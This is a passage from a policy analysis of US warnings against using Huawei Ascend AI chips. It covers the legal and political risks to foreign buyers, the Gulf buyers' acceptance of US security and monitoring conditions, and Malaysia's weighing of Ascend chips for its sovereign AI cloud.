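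Huawei's bid in Egypt may include the 910B, a chip named in the US warning. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, reports that Huawei offered 950s for training and 600 chips for inference that could be either 950s or older 910Bs. Using only 950s would keep the 910B out of Egypt's data centres but leave the legal risk much the same.

GP10 applies less clearly to renting. It forbids "use", among other activities, and a foreign company that rents an Ascend chip over the internet is arguably using it. Hamamoto (2026), in *Why “Using” Huawei Ascend 910B Can Violate U.S. Export Rules*, distinguishes a customer who doesn't know what hardware a cloud service runs on from one who picks a service advertised as running on Ascend. He works for a Japanese company that sells export-compliance software, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the distinction follows from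 the knowledge test. Customers of Huawei's new overseas Ascend 950 service would find it hard to claim they didn't know which chips they were renting.

### What changed when BIS dropped "anywhere in the world"

BIS issued the guidance with a press release stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported the same day. BIS replaced that sentence within a week. The revised release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

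The change did not alter a buyer's legal position, because a press release doesn't set the rules and BIS kept the guidance itself. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) confirmed that the guidance remained. It is still addressed to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad", which means much the same as the deleted phrase. If anything, the new sentence describes the law more accurately, because the first press release described all use of Ascend chips as a violation. Using one breaks US rules only if a breach occurred earlier in the chip's history and the user knew that this was at least highly probable.

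The change mattered more politically. The United States and China had just agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva that cut US tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% (Fortune, 2025), and Beijing complained that the chip warning undermined those talks (The Japan Times). BIS gave no public reason for the new wording, but foreign buyers could reasonably conclude that Washington might soften its position on Ascend for the sake of trade with China. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the restrictions were still the same in substance (CGTN).

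### What a buyer could lose

BIS threatens violators with imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges. Hamamoto puts the maximum civil fine at about $360,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher, and the maximum prison term at 20 years. A foreign official who never travels to the United States is unlikely to be imprisoned there, and a foreign ministry could refuse to pay a fine.

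Losing access to American technology is a more realistic danger. BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by US export rules. Crowell & Moring point out that BIS can do this whenever it decides a company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no American law. A buyer with a strong legal argument against the Ascend guidance could therefore still lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

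BIS could also apply pressure without listing anyone. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian neocloud that installed Ascend chips in one building and wanted Nvidia chips for another would need a licence from the same agency that had warned it against Ascend. BIS could refuse or delay the licence.

American suppliers might choose to do less business with Ascend users. Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that BIS officials have told industry groups they read GP10 very broadly. The officials think a company breaks the rule if it sends a part that someone else will build into a server containing an advanced Chinese chip, or if it updates software that supports the use of such a chip. Lichtenbaum suggests that companies find out whether their customers have these chips and ask them to confirm that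 they comply with US rules. So a telecoms operator with a single Ascend cluster might have to answer questions from the American firms that supply its network cards and databases.

GP10 also expressly forbids financing, so an international bank that lends for an Ascend data centre takes on legal risk for a loan that may be a tiny part of its business. Chinese state banks have much less reason to worry, so the warning makes a buyer of Ascend more dependent on Chinese credit.

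In the invented example of the telecoms operator, legal risk reduced the value of Huawei's $60 million system by $15 million. The maximum fine would be twice the price, or $120 million, so a one-in-eight chance of paying it would account for the $15 million. If losing American suppliers would cost the operator $500 million, a 3% chance of losing them would have the same expected cost, even without a fine.

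### Whether BIS has punished anyone

Neither Bloomberg's September 2026 report on Malaysia nor Hamamoto's guide, updated that October, mentions a penalty against a foreign user of Ascend chips. Hamamoto illustrates the potential cost of enforcement with the hard-drive maker Seagate, which agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling about 7.4 million drives to Huawei without the necessary licences. Seagate was supplying Huawei, not using its chips, and it settled two years before the Ascend guidance. Investigations can stay secret for years, so BIS may have opened cases that aren't publicly known.

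The largest group of potential offenders is in China, because Chinese customers buy nearly all of Huawei's Ascend chips and BIS made no exception for them. DeepSeek has even published detailed performance figures from the Ascend chips that serve its customers. BIS could therefore make an example of a user without looking in third countries such as Egypt or Malaysia.

BIS acted much faster on the Russian aircraft. Three weeks after publishing its first list in March 2022, it issued orders that cut Aeroflot and two other Russian airlines off from American goods. Those airlines depended on American parts, and Washington had already decided to isolate Russia. It does not want to isolate Malaysia or Egypt, and would like their governments to buy American chips.

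### China's threat to those who comply

On 21 May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry responded by warning that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would bear the legal consequences, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. The 2021 law forbids people and organisations to implement discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies. A Chinese company harmed by a breach can sue for damages in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the assets in China of those it holds responsible for discriminatory measures, refuse them visas and ban business with them.

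Beijing has since strengthened these powers. In April 2026, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued two sets of regulations that took effect immediately. The first protects supply chains. Foreign organisations that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies, or whose discriminatory measures cause substantial harm, can face trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). The second targets foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial, which is how it regards the Ascend guidance. These regulations provide for a "malicious entity list" of foreign actors who comply with such laws, and executives and compliance staff could be personally at risk, according to Mondaq. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) lists export controls among the measures that the two sets are meant to counter.

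A few weeks later, Beijing showed it was willing to use such powers. On 24 April, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on five Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. On 2 May, the Commerce Ministry forbade compliance with those sanctions, using blocking rules that had gone unused for five years (Fortune (2026)). Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese people and companies, foreign nationals in China, and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. A similar order on Ascend would bind a foreign bank's subsidiary in Shanghai, but not a ministry in Cairo with no presence in China.

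### Risk from both sides

Suppose a telecoms operator in Southeast Asia asks an international bank, with offices in New York and a subsidiary in Shanghai, to finance an Ascend data centre. If the bank lends, it may violate GP10. If it refuses and cites the BIS guidance, Huawei or the Chinese government could accuse it of carrying out a discriminatory American measure. The easiest way for the bank to avoid both risks is to refuse on commercial grounds, such as doubts that the data centre will make money.

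Buyers also have an incentive to keep legal and political motives out of writing. A manufacturer with factories in China can safely choose Nvidia for its faster chips, but an internal memo that rejects Ascend because of the BIS guidance could become evidence in a Chinese court. A company that picks Ascend would be equally unwise to write that it wanted to escape American controls. Public explanations are therefore weak evidence of why a buyer chose one supplier over the other. People close to Malaysia's government may be telling the truth when they describe its choice of chips as purely commercial, but a careful lawyer would also advise them to say so.

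The two threats do not affect every organization equally. A neocloud with American chips, American software and no business in China has far more to fear from BIS than from Beijing. A commodities company that sells mostly to China may worry more about Beijing. A government ministry with few assets in either country is relatively safe from both, though its suppliers may still be exposed.

### How much the warning deters

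Foreign lawyers have reason to doubt the guidance. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for the broadest reading "unclear", because a company whose part ends up in the same server as an Ascend is arguably neither using nor servicing the Ascend. His criticism doesn't affect the central claim about buyers and users, but that claim is also open to doubt because it depends on presumptions about how Huawei makes each chip. BIS's case is probably strongest for older Ascends containing dies from TSMC, which relies heavily on American equipment. The case will get weaker if Chinese factories replace their American tools and design software.

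The guidance may also be open to challenge over how BIS issued it. The same press release announced that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that this non-enforcement policy was itself a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An Ascend user might make the same argument against the guidance, but the office has not ruled on whether the guidance is a rule, and the law firm expected even the May decision to have little practical effect.

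These arguments would help a buyer in court, but few companies want to end up there. A neocloud that needs new Nvidia chips every year can't risk a long dispute with the agency that licenses them, even if it would eventually win. The legal doubts should therefore matter less to companies than how likely they think BIS is to act.

Without enforcement, that fear is likely to fade. Malaysia backed away from an Ascend project in May 2025, and some Trump officials took this as proof that the guidance worked. By September 2026, Malaysia was considering the 910C, one of the three chips BIS had named. Stan notes that no government had openly refused to follow the guidance by that point. Washington was relying mainly on persuasion and rival offers, including a bid by Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft for Egypt's data centres.

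If the warning is weaker, Nvidia is also more likely to lose sales because of governance features. In the telecoms example, Nvidia's lead over Huawei was $35 million. If the operator decided that BIS would never act, the $15 million of legal risk would disappear and the lead would fall to $20 million. An operator that put the burden of location reporting at $25 million would then switch to Huawei, when before it would have stayed with Nvidia.

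Governments are harder to deter than companies. Putting a friendly country's ministry on the Entity List would damage relations that Washington is trying to improve, and might drive the country closer to China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does threaten whole countries with import restrictions and new chip licence requirements if they tolerate evasion of the agency's November rule. But that rule is about Chinese companies' access to American chips, and BIS has not publicly attached the same threat to the Ascend guidance.

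The US warning may deter companies more easily than governments, and a government usually needs a company to run its data centre. A ministry with its own technical staff and a Chinese loan could probably buy a few thousand Ascend chips and accept the risk. A telecoms operator or AI cloud provider whose business depends on American hardware would be risking that business for one contract. Telekom Malaysia, the operator the Malaysian government selected for its AI project, already sells an AI computing service that runs on Nvidia chips.

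## The Gulf: buyers who accepted US conditions

The fourth premise is that enough buyers switch to Huawei because of governance features. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are a useful first test because in 2025 Huawei offered Ascend chips to both while Washington was demanding strict security terms for American ones. Their leading AI companies chose the American chips and accepted the terms. How far their choice generalizes to other buyers depends on whether Huawei was a realistic alternative for the Gulf companies.

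### Huawei's offers in 2025

By July 2025, Huawei had approached potential customers in both countries, proposing to sell older Ascend 910B chips in the low thousands and provide remote access to a more advanced system in China. Organisations in the UAE, including Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, showed no interest, according to the Bloomberg report on Advisor Perspectives. MBZUAI presumably needs far fewer chips than a national AI company.

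Saudi Arabia was more receptive. One person familiar with the talks said those with the Saudi Data & AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, were advanced. According to Lee (2026) in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, the Saudi government already knew Huawei well and had signed an agreement with it in 2020 to develop AI for Arabic script and speech. SDAIA declined to comment, and it was unclear whether the agency would go ahead.

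Nobody quoted by Bloomberg said why SDAIA was interested. Nvidia's monitoring software can't have been the reason, because Nvidia announced it only five months later. Officials there might have worried about the tracking bill before Congress, but stalled US licences were a more immediate problem.

Huawei's offers were also tiny by Gulf standards. An order of 3,000 910Bs would have provided about as much computing power as 350 Nvidia B300s.

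### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump announced several large AI deals on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE deal provided for a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised "robust US security standards" and a joint working group within 30 days, but gave no details of the standards. The agreement allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, was to receive 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, according to Fortune (2025).

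Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington, wrote in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that Emirati organisations would keep American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment". This meant extensive physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, third-party checks, and active oversight by both governments.

Al Otaiba added that this was "nothing new", since the UAE already operates advanced American weapons and runs a civil nuclear programme under strict safeguards agreed with Washington. A government with that history may object less to data centre audits than one that has never admitted American inspectors.

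### Delay, and a dispute in Washington

The deals did not bring chips quickly. Sales to both countries still needed US licences, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that approvals moved slowly until November.

US officials disagreed about whether to hurry the Gulf deals, and each side cited Huawei's offers as evidence. Supporters feared that Huawei would lock in customers with small sales and supply them in bulk later. Opponents pointed out that Huawei was offering only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones. They argued that Washington could therefore take its time and use Nvidia's dominance to obtain stricter security conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, warned lawmakers in June 2025 not to take too much comfort from China's low output, because its ambitions were global.

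Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that security hawks in the administration also worried about the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing and the risk that computing equipment or AI systems there could benefit China's military. Faster sales would have kept Huawei out but would not have addressed those concerns.

In October 2025, the Commerce Department approved the first chip exports under the UAE agreement, but only for projects run by American companies such as Oracle and Microsoft. Microsoft's president said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions." The department left out G42, the state-backed Abu Dhabi AI company central to the plan.

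G42 responded by advertising its security. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its systems to "meet and exceed license conditions" (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). With those measures, it had already obtained licences for Nvidia chips in 2024, under the Biden administration. As alternatives to waiting for Nvidia's chips, G42 was also building computing capacity inside the United States and working with the American companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm.

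The delay did not push G42 to Huawei, even though Huawei was looking for customers in the UAE. This is evidence against the claim that buyers who wait too long for a licence will turn to China, at least when the buyer is so heavily invested in American technology. It also supports the officials who thought Washington could take its time. But Huawei has since begun bidding abroad with its best chip, so another six-month delay might be riskier now.

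### The November 2025 authorisations

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. Each company could spend about $1.4 billion, based on the $40,000 price that Epoch AI assumed for a B300, the chip inside the GB300. Matching that computing power on paper would take roughly 240,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950s, or 16% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

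Even these authorisations were small compared with the companies' plans. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs around 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill 7% of a 1-gigawatt site. The full Abu Dhabi cluster would need about 2.5 million, nearly ten times the equivalent of Huawei's entire 2026 output. The Sun Daily's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* (2025) reports that Humain and Nvidia planned to deploy up to 600,000 units of Nvidia's AI hardware over three years.

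The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not list the requirements, and Hawkins's sources would not describe them. The Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them so that companies could plan.

Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that the Saudi talks covered ways for Washington to oversee how the chips operate inside Saudi facilities, and that the agreement would confine the chips to pre-approved uses. If the final licence included those terms, Humain accepted conditions more intrusive than location reporting, because Washington would have a say in what the chips do.

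Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August 2025 that the supply of chips depended on "the governance and the protocols" as well as US approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). By late October he had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

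G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor, and promised to divest from Huawei. These steps cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. G42 also told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment.

These promises make the companies' later behaviour harder to interpret. If Humain came to dislike Nvidia's monitoring and bought Ascend chips instead, it would break a guarantee to the US government, which licenses its Nvidia chips. Continued purchases from Nvidia therefore can't show how Humain would have weighed the monitoring if it had been free to buy from Huawei.

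The promises also bind only the companies that made them. Lee counts dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, mostly for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a disclosed value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. In April 2026, Huawei's cloud division extended its AI model rental service to both countries. SDAIA could still buy from Huawei without breaking Humain's promise, though the US government might consider that a breach.

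### Audits and guards, or checks by the chip

The known conditions in the Gulf are audits, physical security, screening and reporting. None of the published documents on the authorisations requires a chip to report its location or attest to its firmware, but the licences are confidential and could contain such a term.

*Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, gives the best description of the conditions in practice. The firm is the US-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi research university, and some of its staff helped design G42's controls while at another firm. It has an interest in showing that such controls work and that buyers should pay outsiders to check them.

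A data centre run this way controls entry with biometric scans and runs background checks on everyone who works there. It screens the identities and affiliations of all users, including remote ones, before they can log in, and approves their work project by project. Staff track the hardware by serial number from purchase to disposal, and there are limits on sending trained models abroad. A third party monitors and reports on all this. Alvarez & Marsal list hardware attestation among the technologies that can strengthen these controls, but do not think technology is enough without people who are accountable for the results.

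G42's own rules are stricter in places. Semafor reports that G42 does not allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centres. Its monitoring can also detect changes in computing use that might mean a customer is building a model large enough to raise security concerns. This requires watching customers' activity much more closely than a location check would.

All this is expensive and slow to set up. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large AI project starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to reach verified operation at scale, and that compliance takes a single-digit percentage of the project's total cost. At 5%, the invented telecoms operator from the earlier example would pay at least $5 million for compliance on its $100 million Nvidia system, compared with $1.5 million for staff to run Nvidia's monitoring software. The delay could cost the operator more than either of these amounts.

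The Gulf companies have therefore accepted a heavier burden than the current software would impose. For a buyer already subject to these audits, location reporting looks like a small addition. The companies may not accept every governance feature, though. A kill switch, for example, might cost nothing to run but would let Washington shut down a $1.4 billion data centre.

### G42's offer to track its own chips

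In February 2026, three months after its authorisation, G42 proposed more monitoring through a "common operating picture" that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. The plan included location checks and cryptographic tracking of computing use. G42 did not explain how it would check location, so the system might rely on records and inspections instead of signals from the chips.

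The tracking of computing use would go further than Fleet Intelligence, which collects readings on how busy a chip is. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot in which the system tracks every workload and gives American partners real-time visibility. The UAE was proposing this even though Mike Flynn of the trade group ITI had warned that workload checks would alarm foreign customers.

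Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 was doing this "on a voluntary basis". He said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using the clusters improperly, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. The State Department's summary of a 26 March meeting with the UAE also suggests that tracking was not a condition of the November licence. According to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the summary described G42's Regulated Technology Environment as already operational, but the common operating picture as an additional mechanism that G42 and its partners were "exploring".

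"Voluntary" overstates G42's freedom to refuse, though. American companies had received licences under the May agreement before G42 did, and it needed Washington's consent for further chips. At the March meeting, the United States promised the UAE continued access "with demonstrable security compliance".

G42 also cared about sovereignty. Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to the CLOUD Act, an American law on data stored abroad. Emirati officials saw it and similar Chinese laws as a threat to their control over data. The lobby group TechNet predicted a similar reaction to chip tracking. But G42 responded by building data centres that it controlled and filling them with Western hardware, partly to avoid Chinese backdoors.

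### The UAE's new export status

In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual export licences. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July. It also removed the UAE from two restricted groups, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological items.

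The change did not open the UAE to AI chips generally. As Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains, access depends on the buyer, not the country. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted three sets of recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
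| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| All others, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

The exemption for G42 and Core42 has an unusual deadline. If they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must reapply to keep it. Requiring a national champion to change its nationality or risk losing easy access to chips is a much bigger demand than requiring its chips to respond to a ping. For now, G42 has better access than most companies in the Gulf.

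The rule does not mention location checks or attestation. Government agencies can now buy advanced chips without a licence, which reduces one source of US oversight because BIS can no longer attach licence conditions to those sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security credited the UAE with a commitment to preventing diversion, but its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) puts more emphasis on the military partnership, including Emirati support for a US operation called Epic Fury, and on the UAE's promise to match investment at home with investment in American data centres. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and few countries could offer that much to win goodwill. G42's openness about tracking may also have helped. The easing came five months after the company's proposal and fits Senator Tom Cotton's argument that better tracking makes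 officials more willing to approve sales.

Companies with the new status must still obey restrictions based on who will use the chips, according to the Federal Register text on the July rule. Under the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026, G42 would probably need a licence for new chips if it served a large Chinese customer. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on individual approvals.

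### What Gulf conduct says about other buyers

The simplest interpretation is that governance conditions don't drive buyers away. Two state-backed companies accepted audits and outside monitors, and neither went to Huawei during a six-month delay. One of them also offered to let Americans follow its workloads. In May 2026, Al Otaiba said of American technology, "We are not hedging," and confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

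But G42 and Humain had little choice. Huawei could offer them only about 1% of the computing power that Washington authorised in November, on older chips and with a US legal warning attached. In the model of a buyer's choice, Nvidia's lead over Huawei was so large that almost no realistic burden from governance features could have outweighed it, so a buyer would accept location reporting even if it strongly disliked it. The two companies were also protecting their countries' relations with Washington, which are worth more to them than any chip order.

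The second interpretation explains G42 and Humain better. Neither was a pivotal buyer, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how a ministry would choose if it wanted 2,000 chips and could get them from either supplier. On compliance, Alvarez & Marsal similarly notes that KAUST and G42 had backing from heads of state, years to plan, individually negotiated licence terms and steady access to advisers, and doubts that the next buyers will have the same advantages.

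Timing is another limitation, because both companies committed to American chips well before Nvidia made its monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. G42 rents out computing power through Core42, so the requirement may apply to it. Its earlier conduct suggests that it would comply, but G42 had accepted only licence conditions and merely proposed going further.

Still, the Gulf cases rule out the strongest version of the argument, in which governments that care about sovereignty refuse American oversight on principle. The UAE cares a great deal about control over its data but accepted oversight because it got something it valued more. The Gulf cases also show a limit to the sales Nvidia could lose over governance features. Huawei can't fill huge orders, so the sales at risk are mostly small. Nvidia would have to lose more than a hundred contracts the size of Huawei's bid in Egypt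 before the lost sales matched the computing power Washington authorised for G42 alone.

MBZUAI and SDAIA come closer to useful tests, because a few thousand Ascends might have met a real need at either. MBZUAI wasn't interested, but it belongs to the same state as G42, whose access to Nvidia's chips was then under negotiation. SDAIA was interested, but American licences had stalled at the time, and Nvidia did not yet have any tracking software that SDAIA could have objected to.

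## Southeast Asia: Malaysia's choice and the rule on remote access

Gulf AI companies wanted far more chips than Huawei could deliver, so their choice of Nvidia is weak evidence about smaller buyers. Malaysia's government is planning a national AI system that Huawei could supply in full, and in September 2026 Bloomberg's sources said the government was leaning towards Ascend. Malaysia also has a large commercial data-centre industry that depends on American chips and has different needs from the government.

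### The announcement of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS published its warning about Ascend chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI system that she said ran on them. According to her prepared remarks, Malaysia would be the first country to use Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. The government distanced itself from the plan a day later (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason (w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*).

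The size of the plan is unclear. SoyaCincau's *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (2026) takes the 3,000 units to be chips, while Malay Mail (2025) takes them to be servers. Huawei's standard Ascend server holds eight chips, so 3,000 servers would contain about 24,000 chips.

Teo said the system she launched ran on only eight Ascend chips, enough for one server, and that the Malaysian company Skyvast operated it, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Huawei then said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, Malay Mail reported. Both accounts could be true if Huawei had lent Skyvast the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry called the project a private initiative between the two companies, outside any national programme, and reaffirmed the country's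 "sovereign right" to set its own policy (Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025)).

The retraction is weaker evidence that the BIS warning worked than some Trump officials thought. If Huawei's account is right, the Malaysian government had not placed an order that it could cancel.

Governance features cannot explain why Skyvast turned to Huawei. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2025, before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and eight months before Nvidia announced its monitoring software. A likelier influence is the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Malaysia's imports of American chips from mid-May if the Trump administration had not dropped it.

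Teo's own complaint was mainly about relying on other countries' cloud services. At the launch she complained of "foreign infrastructures, cloud dependencies, and barriers to high-performance computing", according to Domino Theory, a news site that covers Asia. She also welcomed data now staying "purely in Malaysia", according to Developing Telecoms.

### Malaysia's permit rule for American chips

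Washington had another reason to watch Malaysia. In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government said servers that might contain such chips had gone on to Malaysia and that it did not know their final destination (Fortune (2025)). In early July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

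Ten days after that report, on 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The clause requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if it knows or suspects that someone will misuse the item.

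The rule earned Malaysia some credit in Washington. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary that October, Senator Cotton praised Malaysian officials for tightening controls to keep their access to American chips, though he still called the country "a high-risk transshipment point" (Office of Senator Cotton (2025)). Malaysia was helping to enforce American export policy, which suggests that its government values that access highly.

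The permit applies only when a chip leaves the country or passes through it. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet needs no permit, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

### The 2 billion ringgit project

In October 2025, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, announced plans for a sovereign AI cloud (Chee, 2025, *Anwar: Malaysia To Establish Sovereign AI Cloud*). The government budgeted 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) and chose state-owned Telekom Malaysia by public tender to run the infrastructure. The company already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network, according to SoyaCincau.

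Bloomberg reported on 7 September 2026 that the Malaysian government was seriously considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for the project. Selecting it would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that the government had not announced a supplier and that it was unclear how many chips it wanted.

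The 910C is an odd choice for a buyer worried about US law. BIS named the chip in its warning, and many 910Cs contain dies from TSMC, which probably strengthens the US legal case. Availability may explain the choice, since Stan describes the newer 950 as still in limited production.

Neither side treated the decision as final. Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council planned to visit Washington later in September to discuss American concerns. SoyaCincau reported that the government was also considering another tender in which Nvidia and AMD could compete.

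On 19 November 2026, the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that the United States had pledged $50 million towards Malaysia's AI cloud, which would open the project to American technology companies. Malaysia would still invest its own 2 billion ringgit. The Malaysian government does not appear to have named a chip supplier since, so Huawei may still win all or part of the order.

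The American contribution is only about a tenth of Malaysia's, but it could pay for a useful number of chips. At $40,000 each, $50 million would buy 1,250 Nvidia B300s, which on paper have as much computing power as about 5,300 Huawei 910Cs.

### What drew Malaysia to Huawei

Control over national data is the best-documented reason for the project. The government wants to keep sensitive military and intelligence data inside the country. In September 2025, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said officials were studying foreign laws, including America's CLOUD Act, as part of a review of cloud security (The Vibes' *Govt reviewing cloud security and data sovereignty* (2025)). In July 2026, Anwar said that the Act "has created some issues" and that Malaysia needed a sovereign cloud to protect critical data (Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal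 Data* (2026)).

The CLOUD Act is a good reason to choose Telekom Malaysia over Amazon or Microsoft, but hardly a reason to choose Huawei chips over Nvidia's. The Act covers only data that a US company controls, and Nvidia does not control a customer's documents merely because it made the chips. If Telekom Malaysia ran Nvidia chips in its own buildings, the documents on them would be about as safe from an order under the Act as on Ascend chips.

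The Malaysian conglomerate YTL is already an example of this arrangement. It developed the country's first large language model and built an AI data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips, and the government has welcomed both as steps towards sovereign AI.

Nvidia's monitoring software complicates this slightly, because Nvidia would hold data on how busy a customer's chips were, and an American court could demand it. But the software was still optional when Bloomberg reported Malaysia's interest in Huawei, so Telekom Malaysia could have bought Nvidia chips and left the software off.

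Stan gives data rather than price as the reason for considering Huawei, whereas Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) cites Huawei's steep discounts during a global memory shortage that could last until 2030. A 910C offers more computing power per dollar than a $40,000 B300 only if it costs less than about $9,400. To offer more memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for running existing models, it would need to cost less than $16,000. Huawei might accept such a price to win its first foreign government customer, but no price for the Malaysian offer is public.

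Malaysia may also be hedging between the United States and China. In May 2025, Anwar called China "an important neighbor" but stressed that the United States was Malaysia's "number one" investor and bought 60% of its electronics exports (Fortune (2025)). He has repeatedly offered Malaysia as neutral territory to chip companies from both sides. A small Huawei system for the government, alongside a much larger commercial industry built on Nvidia chips, would suit that policy.

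Anwar also objects to Washington's claim of authority over other countries' trade, including what Malaysian companies may do. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, he said that Malaysia would not follow US technology sanctions on China where they involved companies outside American jurisdiction. "We are free to do what we like," he said, according to Sipalan and Azmi in *Malaysia welcomes US firms, not sanctions, amid chips push*. Anwar, Teo and Fahmi did not object to location reporting or attestation in any of these remarks.

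The government regards any decision on the chips as purely commercial, according to one person familiar with discussions in Anwar's administration who spoke to Bloomberg (Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). That is hard to accept in full, because the project exists to give the state control over its data, and governments don't usually send national security officials to Washington to discuss an ordinary purchase. The government may still choose between suppliers on price once it has concluded that either would be safe enough.

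### The remote access rule

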